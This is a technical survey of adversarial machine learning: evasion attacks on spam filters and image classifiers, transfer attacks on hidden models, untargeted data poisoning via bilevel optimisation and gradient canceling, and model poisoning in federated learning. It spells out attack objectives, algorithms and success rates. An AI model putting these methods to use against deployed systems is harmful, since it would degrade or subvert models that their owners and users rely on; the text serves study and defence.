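In a second paper from the same year, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested two filters trained on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, no matter which half. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best source of such words, the spammer needed 112 for one filter and 149 for the other. But the best source for each filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer who guessed wrong would have needed 257 or 735, depending on the filter. If the spammer could send test messages to the filter first, 30 words were enough.

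Graham's point about each recipient's private vocabulary applies to a filter trained on one person's mail. These two filters learned from many users' mail, so the spammer only had to know what people in general write about.

Biggio and Roli recount that from 2005 spammers also put their text inside attached pictures, and when filters became able to extract the text, spammers obscured it with random noise. Most later research on evasion concerns photograph classifiers, which usually have more than two classes, so the attacker can also choose which wrong answer to cause.

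### Any wrong class or a chosen one

Let $f_l(x)$ be the score that a classifier gives to class $l$ for input $x$. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. If $k$ is the true class and $t$ is a wrong class that the attacker wants, Biggio and Roli's two objectives for the altered input $x'$ are

$$\text{error-generic:} \quad \max_{x'} \Big[ \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x') \Big]$$

$$\text{error-specific:} \quad \max_{x'} \Big[ f_t(x') - \max_{l \neq t} f_l(x') \Big]$$

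In both cases $x'$ must stay within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original, and the attack succeeds if the quantity in brackets is positive.

The error-generic attack is never harder than the error-specific one. If some $x'$ gives class $t$ the highest score, then $t$ scores higher than the true class $k$, so the first bracket is also positive. Any input that works for the error-specific attacker therefore works for the error-generic attacker, who can use all the other wrong classes too. The error-generic attacker only has to move the input as far as the nearest wrong class, so the two attacks are equally hard only if that class is $t$.

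A small example shows how the nearest class is found. Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and each score is a linear function of the input, $f_l(x) = w_l \cdot x + b_l$. For an image of class A, the shortest change that lets B catch up has length

$$\frac{f_A(x) - f_B(x)}{\lVert w_A - w_B \rVert}$$

The numerator is A's lead, and the denominator is how fast the attacker can reduce it. If A leads B by 0.5 and C by 1.8, and the weight differences have lengths 1 and 2, the distances are 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 for B and 1.8 / 2 = 0.9 for C. The attacker can close the gap to C twice as fast, but that gap is more than three times as large. If he can change the input by at most 0.7, he can cause an error but cannot make the model choose C. Even a change of 0.9 may not be enough for C, because it may also raise B's score, and C has to beat B too.

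Deep networks are not linear, so attackers find their way by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the loss. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, k)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x - \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, t)\big)$$

An error-generic attack increases the loss $J$ for the true label, whereas an error-specific attack reduces it for the label the attacker wants.

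Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how much the choice of wrong class matters. They developed a slower attack that searches for the smallest change that works, and ran it on handwritten digits (MNIST), on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. It succeeded every time. The average size of the change, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, was:

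| Images | Easiest wrong class | Random wrong class | Hardest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

On ImageNet, causing a misclassification as a random wrong class took a change about three times as large as causing one as the easiest class. The true ratio may be higher, because Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 of the wrong classes for each image and may have missed the easiest one. When they counted altered pixels instead, the attack needed 48 for the easiest class, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest. The gap narrowed when they measured the largest change to any single pixel, which averaged 0.004 for the easiest class and 0.006 for a random one. However, 0.004 is about 1/255, the smallest change a standard 8-bit image can record.

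The gap between causing any error and causing a chosen one is wider for the fast gradient sign method, a cruder attack. On ImageNet, it could produce some error on every image, but it reached a randomly chosen target class only 2 percent of the time and never reached the hardest class.

### Which attack is "stronger"?

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful than targeted attacks". Like most work on images, they use "targeted" to mean that the attacker chooses the output. Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) reported in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that targeted attacks were much weaker than untargeted ones. In *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, Lindqvist (2021) treats these findings as conflicting and tries to resolve the conflict by experiment.

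The two statements are compatible because Carlini and Wagner are describing what a method can do, while Kurakin and colleagues are describing how often an attack succeeds when the size of the change is limited. A method that can reach any chosen class can also cause an arbitrary error, since the attacker can try each incorrect class and keep the result that needs the smallest change. A method that only causes arbitrary errors may be unable to reach a chosen class. Reaching a chosen class is also harder, which led to larger changes in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, where the change could grow until the attack worked, and to more failures in the competition, where its size was limited.

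Lindqvist's results agree with the competition's, but some are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, an iterative attack cut a small classifier's accuracy from 84.3 percent to 10.9 when any error would do, and to 44.9 when it aimed for a random class. Those figures are plausible, but the error-specific version of Carlini and Wagner's attack left accuracy at 84.0 percent, and a variant meant to produce more confident errors raised it to 85.7. Carlini and Wagner had succeeded with every target class they tried on the same kind of images, so the most likely explanation is a problem with how the attack was run.

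The competition's sense of "stronger" applies to an attacker who just wants the classifier to fail. A spammer, for example, has little use for a method that can make a classifier output whichever of a thousand classes the attacker chooses.

### One change for every input

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can see each input and calculate a change to suit it. Someone who has tampered with a camera may be able to add a fixed pattern to every picture it takes, but not to calculate a new one for each scene. He needs a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors on many inputs and, unlike a backdoor, requires no access to the training data.

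Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed how to make one in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). The attacker looks for a single change $v$ such that

$$\lVert v \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{P}_x\big( f(x+v) \neq f(x) \big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $f(x)$ is now the class that the model picks, $\varepsilon$ is the size limit and $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which he will accept failure. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the procedure. The attacker collects sample images and starts with $v = 0$. He adds $v$ to the first image. If the model still gives its original answer, he uses DeepFool to find the smallest further change that moves the image into another class, and adds that to $v$. If $v$ is now too large, he shrinks it back to the limit. He then moves on to the next image, and goes through the whole set several times until $v$ fools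 the model on enough of the images.

The procedure drops any image that doesn't fit with the rest, and DeepFool pushes each image towards the nearest wrong class.

One fixed change can fool a linear model on many images, because the direction that moves an image from class A to class B depends only on the weights and is therefore the same for every image of class A. The same change pushes images of class B further into B, so with two classes it can fool the model on only one of them. That is enough for a spammer, whose list of good words is in effect a universal perturbation, since he can add the same list to every message. In deep networks the best direction varies from image to image, so there was no guarantee that a small fixed change would fool them on most images.

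Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested them on 50,000 others. The perturbations changed some networks' answers on more than nine images in ten, and the answers of three well-known designs (VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet) on nearly 80 percent. Not every changed answer is an error, because a network that was wrong about an image may change to the right answer. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the perturbations were no larger than 4 percent of the size (norm) of the image, and about 2,000 sample images were enough to fool a network at least half of the time.

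An attacker who cannot tailor the change to each input still needs a much larger one. A colour image of the size that Carlini and Wagner used has a norm of very roughly 260, so their average change of 0.32 for the easiest class is about 0.12 percent of the image's norm. A universal perturbation of 4 percent is about thirty times as large and works less often. The networks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

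An attacker may not have any sample images. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) presents a way to compute universal perturbations without them, by exploiting the features a network has learned at successive layers. The attacker needs a network to compute the perturbation, but no information about the inputs.

Printed patches go further, because the attacker doesn't have to touch the digital image at all. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a colourful sticker that anyone can place next to an object. They didn't try to hide the change, and confined it to a small area. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, they optimised the patch $p$ over many images $x$, locations $l$ and transformations $t$, such as rotations and changes of size:

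$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l} \big[ \log P\big( \hat{y} \mid A(p, x, t, l) \big) \big]$$

Here $A$ is the operation that pastes the transformed patch into the image, and $\hat{y}$ is the class the attacker wants. Averaging over so many cases means the attacker doesn't need to know the lighting, the camera angle or what else will be in the scene. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99 percent confidence.

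The patch is meant to cause a specific error on any input. The attacker can aim for a specific error because the patch doesn't have to go unnoticed by people. Choosing the class also makes the demonstration more convincing, since a large enough sticker can cause some error just by covering the object.

### Attacking a hidden model

The gradient attacks above need the model's parameters, which most companies keep secret. An attacker without them can collect data similar to the victim's, train a substitute model on it, work out an attack against the substitute, and then try that attack on the real model. If he can query the real model, he can use its answers to label his data, which makes the substitute a closer copy. Attacks that work on both models are said to transfer.

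Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that this works, and the method soon exposed weaknesses in a kind of malware detector that had seemed robust. Earlier that year, two researchers had found that their most aggressive attempt to disguise malicious PDF files got only 0.025 percent of them past a detector, which they attributed to the complicated curve that separates its classes. According to Biggio and Roli, the same researchers later found such detectors vulnerable when they used a substitute and followed its gradient.

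The attacker still needs some idea of how the system works. In Biggio and Roli's example, adding code that never runs is useless against a detector that monitors what a program does as it runs.

Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100 percent of the time, depending on the models and the data. Their competition, which Google Brain organised in 2017, compared error-generic and error-specific attacks against defences that the attackers could neither see nor query. Teams submitted 91 error-generic attacks, 65 error-specific attacks and 107 defences. The limit on how far attackers could change each pixel ranged from 4 to 16 steps out of 255. On 5,000 secret images, the best error-generic attack succeeded 78 percent of the time, and the best error-specific one 40 percent.

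A team from Tsinghua University won both contests. Its members reasoned that a single large step follows the substitute's gradient too crudely, while many small steps adapt the image too closely to that one model. They took several steps, but gave each one momentum from those before it:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_i, k)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_i, k) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + \alpha\, \text{sign}(g_{i+1})$$

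With $\mu = 1$, every earlier gradient counts as much as the latest, so a quirk of the substitute model that affects only one step has less influence on the direction. The attack also targeted eight models at once by averaging their scores, because a change that fools all eight is more likely to fool a ninth.

For the error-specific contest, the team found that its attacks did not transfer at all, so it directly attacked a few widely used models, presumably hoping that other teams had built their defences on them. If so, the score of 40 percent overstates what an error-specific attack could do to an unknown model. Every error-specific attack in the contest also failed completely against at least one defence. The winning error-generic attack did poorly against some defences too, and one held it to 14 percent.

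Attacks that accept any error probably transfer better from a substitute model to the victim than attacks that need a particular error, for two reasons. First, the victim may classify an altered image as B when the substitute classifies it as C, which is a success if any error will do but a failure if the attacker wanted C. Second, an attacker who accepts any error can aim for the nearest class and leave a margin. Suppose the boundaries of B and C are 0.5 and 0.9 away on the substitute but 0.6 and 1.1 away on the victim, and the attacker can move the image by at most 1.0. If the directions to B and C are the same on both models, moving the full 1.0 towards B passes the victim's boundary by 0.4, while moving the full 1.0 towards C succeeds on the substitute but falls 0.1 short on the victim.

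A margin also helps an attacker who wants a chosen class, if the limit on the change leaves room for one. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting that controls how much the wrong class wins by. When it was set high enough, images made for an ordinary network also fooled one protected by defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed almost unbreakable. An attacker who is allowed a bigger change therefore has good reason to make it, and Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that evasion should use the smallest possible change.

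### Classes the attacker has never seen

An attacker who doesn't know which classes the victim's model uses can't write down the error-specific objective, because he has no target class $t$ to put in it. He can still try to cause an error by altering the image so that his own substitute model no longer gives its original answer, even if the substitute sorts images into different classes. If both models rely on similar features, the victim's model may well get the image wrong too.

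Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, tried to make error-specific attacks less dependent on a list of classes. Many recent attacks use a generator, a network that takes a clean image and produces an altered one in a single pass. Earlier generators could aim only at classes they had met in training. Sun and colleagues' generator, GAKer, takes a picture of the target object instead of a class label. Another network summarises the picture as a list of features, $f_t$, and GAKer learns to alter the clean image so that its features, $f_s'$, point in the same direction:

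$$\min \left[ 1 - \frac{f_s' \cdot f_t}{\lVert f_s' \rVert\, \lVert f_t \rVert} \right]$$

A second term of the same form does this for the features of the added change alone. Neither term uses class labels, so in principle any picture can serve as the target.

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes, with ResNet-50 as the substitute model, and then targeted classes outside those 200. They changed each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255.

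| Model attacked | Success on unseen target classes |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the substitute) | 41.7% |
| VGG-19 | 26.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 23.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 5.9% |
| DeiT | 5.0% |
| CLIP | 4.4% |
| ViT | 1.4% |

An earlier generator scored at most 0.15 percent on the same test, about the rate expected from guessing among a thousand classes. GAKer does clearly better, but it averages only about 13 percent over the seven hidden models. The paper reports an average of 16.4 percent, which includes the substitute model.

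"Unknown" here means only that the generator wasn't trained on the target class. The attacker still knows which object he wants the model to output and has a picture of it. The victim's model must also have a class for that object. If he supplies a picture of a violin and the model has no class for violins, the best he can get is some other wrong answer. GAKer therefore helps an attacker who has a target in mind but no generator trained for it. Someone who knows nothing about the classes still has to settle for any error.

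### Image and multimodal models since 2025

The argument that any error is at least as easy as a chosen one doesn't depend on how a model works, so it applies to the newest models too. The standard formulation has also survived. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes Carlini and Wagner's attack in the familiar form,

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \mathcal{L}(x + \delta)$$

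where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful attack. Only $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the aim. It falls to zero or below when the model makes any error, or when it picks the class the attacker wants.

The success rates above may not hold for current models, because they all come from models released before 2025. GAKer did worst on ViT and not much better on DeiT. Both are transformers, the design behind most language models, while the substitute was an older type of image network. An attack prepared on an old substitute may therefore transfer poorly to a new model, though an attacker could choose a newer substitute. The 78 percent from the 2017 competition was achieved against that year's defences, so it is weak evidence of how often a similar attack would fool a current system.

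Errors are harder to define for multimodal models, which take in images and reply in text, than for classifiers. There are many right ways to describe an image and countless wrong ones, and a model that calls a dog "a brown animal" isn't wrong. An attacker who wants an exact sentence has a much narrower target than one who will accept any false description, so the difference in difficulty could well be larger than it is for classifiers. Attackers also continue to defeat the safeguards that stop language models from giving harmful answers, and many of them will accept any request that works.

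## How is untargeted poisoning computed, and how much accuracy does it cost?

A poisoner can't test an attack as quickly as someone who alters a photograph to fool a trained classifier. The poisoner has to predict how the poison will affect the developer's training.

### A problem inside a problem

The untargeted poisoner wants to solve

$$\max_{D_p} L(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{where} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_w L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

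Untargeted poisoning involves two nested optimisation problems. The attacker picks the poison $D_p$ to raise the loss on the validation data $D_v$, and the developer then minimises the training loss on the clean data $D_{tr}$ plus the poison. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) points out that this kind of formula also describes a targeted attack if a chosen subset of inputs replaces $D_v$.

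For a very simple model, the attacker can calculate by hand exactly how changing the poison changes the trained model. Suppose the model is a single number $w$, which training sets to the average of the data. There are 99 clean values with an average of 0, and the attacker adds one value, $x$. Training gives $w_* = x/100$, so each increase of 1 in $x$ raises $w_*$ by 0.01.

A neural network has no such formula for $w_*$. The attacker can still split the gradient he needs into two factors:

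$$\frac{\partial L(D_v, w_*)}{\partial D_p} = \frac{\partial L(D_v, w_*)}{\partial w_*} \cdot \frac{\partial w_*}{\partial D_p}$$

The first factor is easy to compute, since it only measures how the validation loss depends on the parameters. The second measures how the trained parameters would change if the poison changed slightly. An attacker who ignores the second factor and treats $w_*$ as fixed gets a gradient of zero, because the poison affects the validation loss only through training. Estimating the second factor by changing one number at a time and retraining is impractical. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so with a thousand poisoned images the attacker would have to retrain the network about three million times before each small update to the poison.

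### Getting hold of the gradient

When training has finished, the gradient of the training loss $f$ is zero. If the attacker shifts the poison a little, the parameters have to shift by just enough to make it zero again, which gives

$$\frac{\partial w_*}{\partial D_p} = -\left(\nabla^2_{ww} f\right)^{-1} \nabla^2_{w D_p} f$$

In the example of the average, $f$ is half the sum of the squared distances $(w - x_i)^2$. The first matrix of second derivatives is the number 100 and the second is $-1$, so the formula gives 1/100, as before.

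In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used such conditions to compute the derivative exactly for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Training such a classifier is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) notes that many attacks on simple models solve the inner problem exactly, which is intractable for neural networks. For a network with 11 million parameters, the matrix $\nabla^2_{ww} f$ has more than $10^{14}$ entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, which it rarely does for a neural network.

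Early experiments were small. The 2012 attack used 100 training images of the digits 1 and 7. When Lu and colleagues repeated it with larger training sets and kept the poison at 3 percent of the clean data, it did less damage.

Muñoz-González and colleagues' back-gradient attack replaces the finished model with one that has had only a limited number of training steps. Each step is an explicit formula, so the attacker can differentiate through all of them, which is called unrolling. Stopping early introduces an error. If each training step moves $w$ a tenth of the way to the average, the gradient after ten steps captures only 65 percent of the true effect of $x$. With a single parameter, the gradient is only too small. In a network, some combinations of parameters settle within a few steps and others take thousands, so after a short run the gradient also points in the wrong direction. A long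 run takes a lot of memory and time. On the full MNIST training set, the back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours to lower the accuracy of a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, by 0.09 percentage points.

A more drastic simplification is to pretend that the attacker and the developer care about the same loss:

$$\max_{D_p} \min_w L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

The poison now appears in the attacker's own objective, so he can differentiate that objective directly with respect to the poison. But adding examples that no model could fit can raise the training loss without making the model any worse on clean inputs. When Lu and colleagues tried this version with 3 percent poison, logistic regression (a simple classifier that adds up weighted features) lost 0.02 points of accuracy, and the convolutional network gained 0.42 points.

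Their own method, total gradient descent ascent, returns to the exact formula but avoids writing out the huge matrix. The attacker doesn't need the inverse itself, only its product with one vector:

$$\text{total gradient} = -\,\nabla^2_{D_p w} f \,\left(\nabla^2_{ww} f\right)^{-1} \nabla_w L(D_v, w)$$

A standard procedure called conjugate gradient approximates that product by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors, which software can do without storing the matrix. The attack alternates between one step that improves the poison and 20 steps of ordinary training. A second network produces the poison by altering real training images without changing their labels. The running time therefore doesn't grow with the number of poisoned images, whereas earlier attacks made them one at a time. The attack is still slow, taking 162 hours on eight processors to poison ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer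 image classifier.

Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, replaced conjugate gradient with an approximation that treats each layer separately. Against a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this cut the running time from 21.5 hours to 6.2 and raised the accuracy loss from 2.04 points to 3.44. For logistic regression on MNIST, the accuracy loss rose from 2.78 points to 5.40. Some of the models' apparent resistance to poisoning was therefore due to poor gradients. Researchers are still looking for better ways to solve the problem, even for logistic regression. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies global optimisation to it, and notes that an earlier attack on related models came with no proof that it was the best possible.

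### Choosing the bad model first

An attacker can also choose a bad model first and then look for training data that would produce it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) show the appeal of this approach in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They took a three-layer network trained on MNIST and edited its parameters directly, choosing the most damaging change up to half the size of the parameters. This lowered the network's accuracy by 20 points. Their earlier poisoning attack had moved the parameters slightly further but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, so it had failed to produce a much worse model that lay within the same distance.

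To find poison that does, they used a method called gradient canceling. Every training example pulls the parameters in some direction, and training comes to rest where the pulls balance. The attacker fixes the bad parameters $w$, measures the average pull of the clean data there, and adjusts the poison until it pulls equally hard the other way:

$$\min_{D_p} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \left\lVert\, g(D_{tr}) + \varepsilon\, g(D_p) \,\right\rVert^2$$

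Here $g$ is the average gradient of the loss at $w$, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. There is no inner problem to solve, because $w$ stays fixed while the attacker optimizes the poison. But training may not reach $w$ even if the clean and poison gradients cancel there, since a network may have many points where they cancel. Lu and colleagues retrained each model from scratch to check whether training reached $w$.

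### When there is too little poison

The pulls can't always balance, because for some models each poison example has only a limited pull. The attacker then needs a minimum number of poison examples, however cleverly he designs each one.

In logistic regression with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, let $z$ be an input multiplied by its label. The model is right about an example when $w \cdot z$ is positive. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-w \cdot z})$, and the component of its gradient along $w$ is

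$$w \cdot g(z) = \frac{-t}{1 + e^{t}}, \qquad t = w \cdot z$$

An example that the bad model gets wrong has a negative $t$ and contributes a positive amount. To cancel it, the poison has to contribute a negative amount, so it must consist of examples that the bad model gets right. If $t$ is close to zero, such an example contributes almost nothing. If $t$ is large, the model is already so sure of the answer that it has little left to learn, and the contribution is again small. The best value of $t$ is about 1.28, which contributes about $-0.28$. The attacker therefore cannot produce the model $w$ unless

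$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \max\left\{ \frac{w \cdot g(D_{tr})}{0.28},\; 0 \right\}$$

Take the smallest possible case, where $z$ is a single number and equals 1 for every clean example. Any model with a negative $w$ then gets every clean example wrong. For $w = -1$, each clean example contributes $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. Dividing by 0.28 (0.2785 to four places) gives 2.63, so the attacker needs 2.63 poison examples for each clean one. Other negative values of $w$ are much cheaper to reach:

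| Target model | Poison needed, relative to clean data | Size of each poison input, relative to a clean one | Poison needed if inputs can be no larger than clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = -1$ | 2.63 | 1.3 | 2.72 |
| $w = -0.1$ | 0.19 | 13 | 1.11 |
| $w = -0.01$ | 0.018 | 128 | 1.01 |

All three models have an accuracy of zero. The threshold therefore applies to one particular model, and an attacker who only wants errors can choose a bad model that is easy to reach. Here, 1.8 percent poisoned data is enough if nobody notices inputs 128 times the normal size. If the inputs must be normal size, the attacker has to supply more than half of the combined data.

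Models that predict a number by minimising squared error have no such threshold. In the example of the average, an attacker can move the model anywhere with one sufficiently extreme value.

For neural networks, the guarantee is weaker. Lu and colleagues prove a version that covers only the last layer, so using more poison than the threshold may still fail to produce the chosen model. With ten classes, the proved threshold is about a quarter of what the two-class formula gives, but they report the two-class figure because it predicted their results better. For the inaccurate ResNet-18 they chose on CIFAR-10, that figure was 1.29 times the amount of clean data, while the proved minimum is about a third of the amount of clean data. The attacker may not need to reach the exact model, though. The chosen model was 21.7 points less accurate than a clean one, and training with only 3 percent poison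 produced a model that was 13.7 points less accurate.

### How much accuracy 3 percent of poison costs

The losses below are in percentage points of test accuracy, with poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data (2.9 percent of the total). TinyImageNet has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Lost to total gradient attack | Lost to gradient canceling |
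|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.0% | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 |

On MNIST, the simplest model loses the most accuracy under both attacks. Cruder methods barely affect deep networks. When Lu and colleagues used MetaPoison, a method designed for targeted attacks, without a target, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.05 points. Adding images with false labels lowered it by 0.16 points.

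A ResNet-18 that loses 5.5 points of accuracy is still right about 89 percent of the time, but it makes twice as many errors as it did before poisoning. After gradient canceling, it makes nearly four times as many. Neither loss makes the model useless, so in most applications neither would count as an availability attack.

The figures for gradient canceling also somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because the poisoned images could contain pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values on MNIST, the accuracy losses fell to 11.3, 3.3 and 5.9 points for the three models. Raising the amount of poison from 3 percent of the clean data to 100 percent increased the loss for ResNet-18 only from 13.7 to 18.3 points, partly because the attack can't make a model much less accurate than the bad model it aims to produce.

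In all these attacks, the attacker knows the model's design. In 2022, Lu and colleagues used MNIST to test poison made for one type of model on other types. Poison made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison made for the convolutional network lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.47 points and logistic regression's by 3.22, about as much as poison made for those models did. An attacker who has to guess the design may therefore do well to guess a complex one, at least for handwritten digits.

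### Models built on ready-made features

Many developers now build an image classifier by taking a network that someone else has already trained to summarise images as lists of features, leaving it unchanged, and training only a final layer on their own labelled images. This layer is essentially logistic regression, which suggests that it should be easier to poison than a whole network.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested this on CIFAR-10. One feature network had been trained on the CIFAR-10 images themselves, without labels, and gave a clean accuracy of 89.7 percent. The other came from ImageNet and gave 93.0 percent. With poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data, the losses in percentage points were:

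| Poisoned images | Features from CIFAR-10 | Features from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient canceling, no limits | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Feature matching, loosest limit tested | 14.4 | 33.5 |
| Feature matching, strictest limit tested | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Gradient canceling, must resemble real images | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Without limits, the poisoned images looked like noise, and their pixel values were about 100 times those of clean images. As in the one-number example, the attacker made up for having few examples by giving each one enormous values. A simple check on pixel values would stop this attack, though not every developer runs one.

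Feature matching is a compromise in which the attacker first finds lists of features that would ruin the final layer, then looks for images that resemble real ones but have roughly those features. This method did far more damage than gradient canceling under a similar restriction. But with the ImageNet features, about a tenth of the poisoned images still stood out by their size, so the figures in the right-hand column may overstate what an inconspicuous attack could do.

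### Why one prediction is easier to move than all of them

Untargeted attackers use a share of poisoned data thousands of times larger than Carlini and colleagues needed to change one answer, but lower accuracy by only a few points. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (*Back to the Drawing Board*, 2021) also consider untargeted attacks harder than targeted ones because they have to affect arbitrary inputs.

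Making a model misclassify many photographs is harder than making it misclassify one, partly because of the clean training data. A model can be wrong about a single new photograph and still fit nearly all the clean data, so training on that data does little to correct the error. But a model that misclassifies a quarter of all photographs will usually misclassify many of the training photographs too. Training on each of those moves the parameters back towards the right answer, and a small amount of poison has to outweigh their combined effect. Poison that pushes one kind of image across a decision boundary may also undo the effect of poison aimed at another kind, because both act on the same parameters.

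This argument has a gap for large networks. A large network could in principle memorise its training set and still fail on everything else, in which case the clean data would not push training away from that model. Ordinary training seldom produces such a model, but the threshold does not rule out poison that would make it do so.

Untargeted poisoning is harder than targeted poisoning only because it aims to cause many more errors. In the 2022 experiment on ResNet-18, about 1,050 poisoned images caused 554 additional errors on 10,000 test images, or roughly two poisoned images per error. Xu and colleagues used 500 poisoned images to try to get a single photograph misclassified, and did not always succeed. An attacker who values all errors equally therefore gets far more errors per poisoned image from an untargeted attack, but not enough to ruin the model.

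### Do deep networks still resist?

The newest results don't change this conclusion for image classifiers. In 2026 Liao and colleagues reported an accuracy loss of 3.44 points, which is larger than the loss from the total gradient attack, but they did not compare their method with gradient canceling. They also found that the networks lost less accuracy than logistic regression did. These experiments used only fairly small datasets. In 2022 Lu and colleagues considered that poisoning a model trained on ImageNet would take too much computation, so it remains unclear how well the results apply to the largest classifiers.

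The main exception requires an attacker who can watch the training. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) let the attacker see the model's parameters at every step and add new poison to each batch of training images. The attacker chooses a harmful gradient to feed into the training, then searches for images that produce a similar gradient. The match is only approximate because an image has far fewer adjustable numbers than the network has parameters.

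Poison making up 1 percent of each batch ruined three out of four training runs of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The attack failed when the developer used Adam, a popular training method that rescales gradients and so limits the size of each step. With Adam, even 20 percent poison lowered the network's best validation accuracy only from about 67 to 62 percent, although the network took 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of 4. The attack also weakened when every poisoned image had to be a near copy of a real one.

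Few outsiders can see a company's model change at each training step, but one common training method deliberately sends the parameters to outsiders.

### One model trained on many devices

In federated learning, a company trains a model on data that never leave its users' devices. The company's server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device trains it a little further on its own data and sends back the change, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round. Google has used this to train next-word prediction for its phone keyboard, Gboard.

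An attacker who controls some of the devices can feed them bad data, or he can tamper with their software and send any update he likes. Sending doctored updates is more powerful. If the server averages 50 updates, one device can send an update 50 times the normal size and have as much influence as all the others combined. Bad data can't easily do this, because the device still computes its update using the normal training procedure.

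Shejwalkar and colleagues object that research on these attacks assumed absurdly many compromised devices, often 20 percent or more. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 percent of them would control 250 million phones. They argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1 percent of devices, and send doctored updates from at most 0.01 percent, since that requires breaking into each one. With the server simply averaging the updates, accuracy under these attacks was:

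| Task | No attack | Bad data on 0.1% of devices | Doctored updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That seems fair for bad data but too strong for doctored updates, which lowered accuracy on handwritten characters by ten points when the attacker controlled one device in ten thousand. Their case is stronger when the server takes a simple precaution, such as scaling down any update above a fixed size. Accuracy then fell by less than one point in most settings, even when the attacker controlled 1 percent of devices.

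Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that an attacker can use laptop software to imitate phones and enrol the fakes as new participants, without breaking into anyone's phone. They also think earlier attacks looked weak because their malicious updates partly cancelled out across rounds. In one test, more than 35 percent of the individual changes in a typical malicious update reversed direction from one round to the next. Their attack picks a random direction for each parameter at the start and pushes that way in every round. Scaling down the updates makes each push smaller, but the pushes still add up. A hundred equal steps in one direction end 100 steps from the start, whereas a hundred in random directions typically end about 10 steps away. They report that the attack broke eight defences and in many cases left the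 model no more accurate than random guessing.

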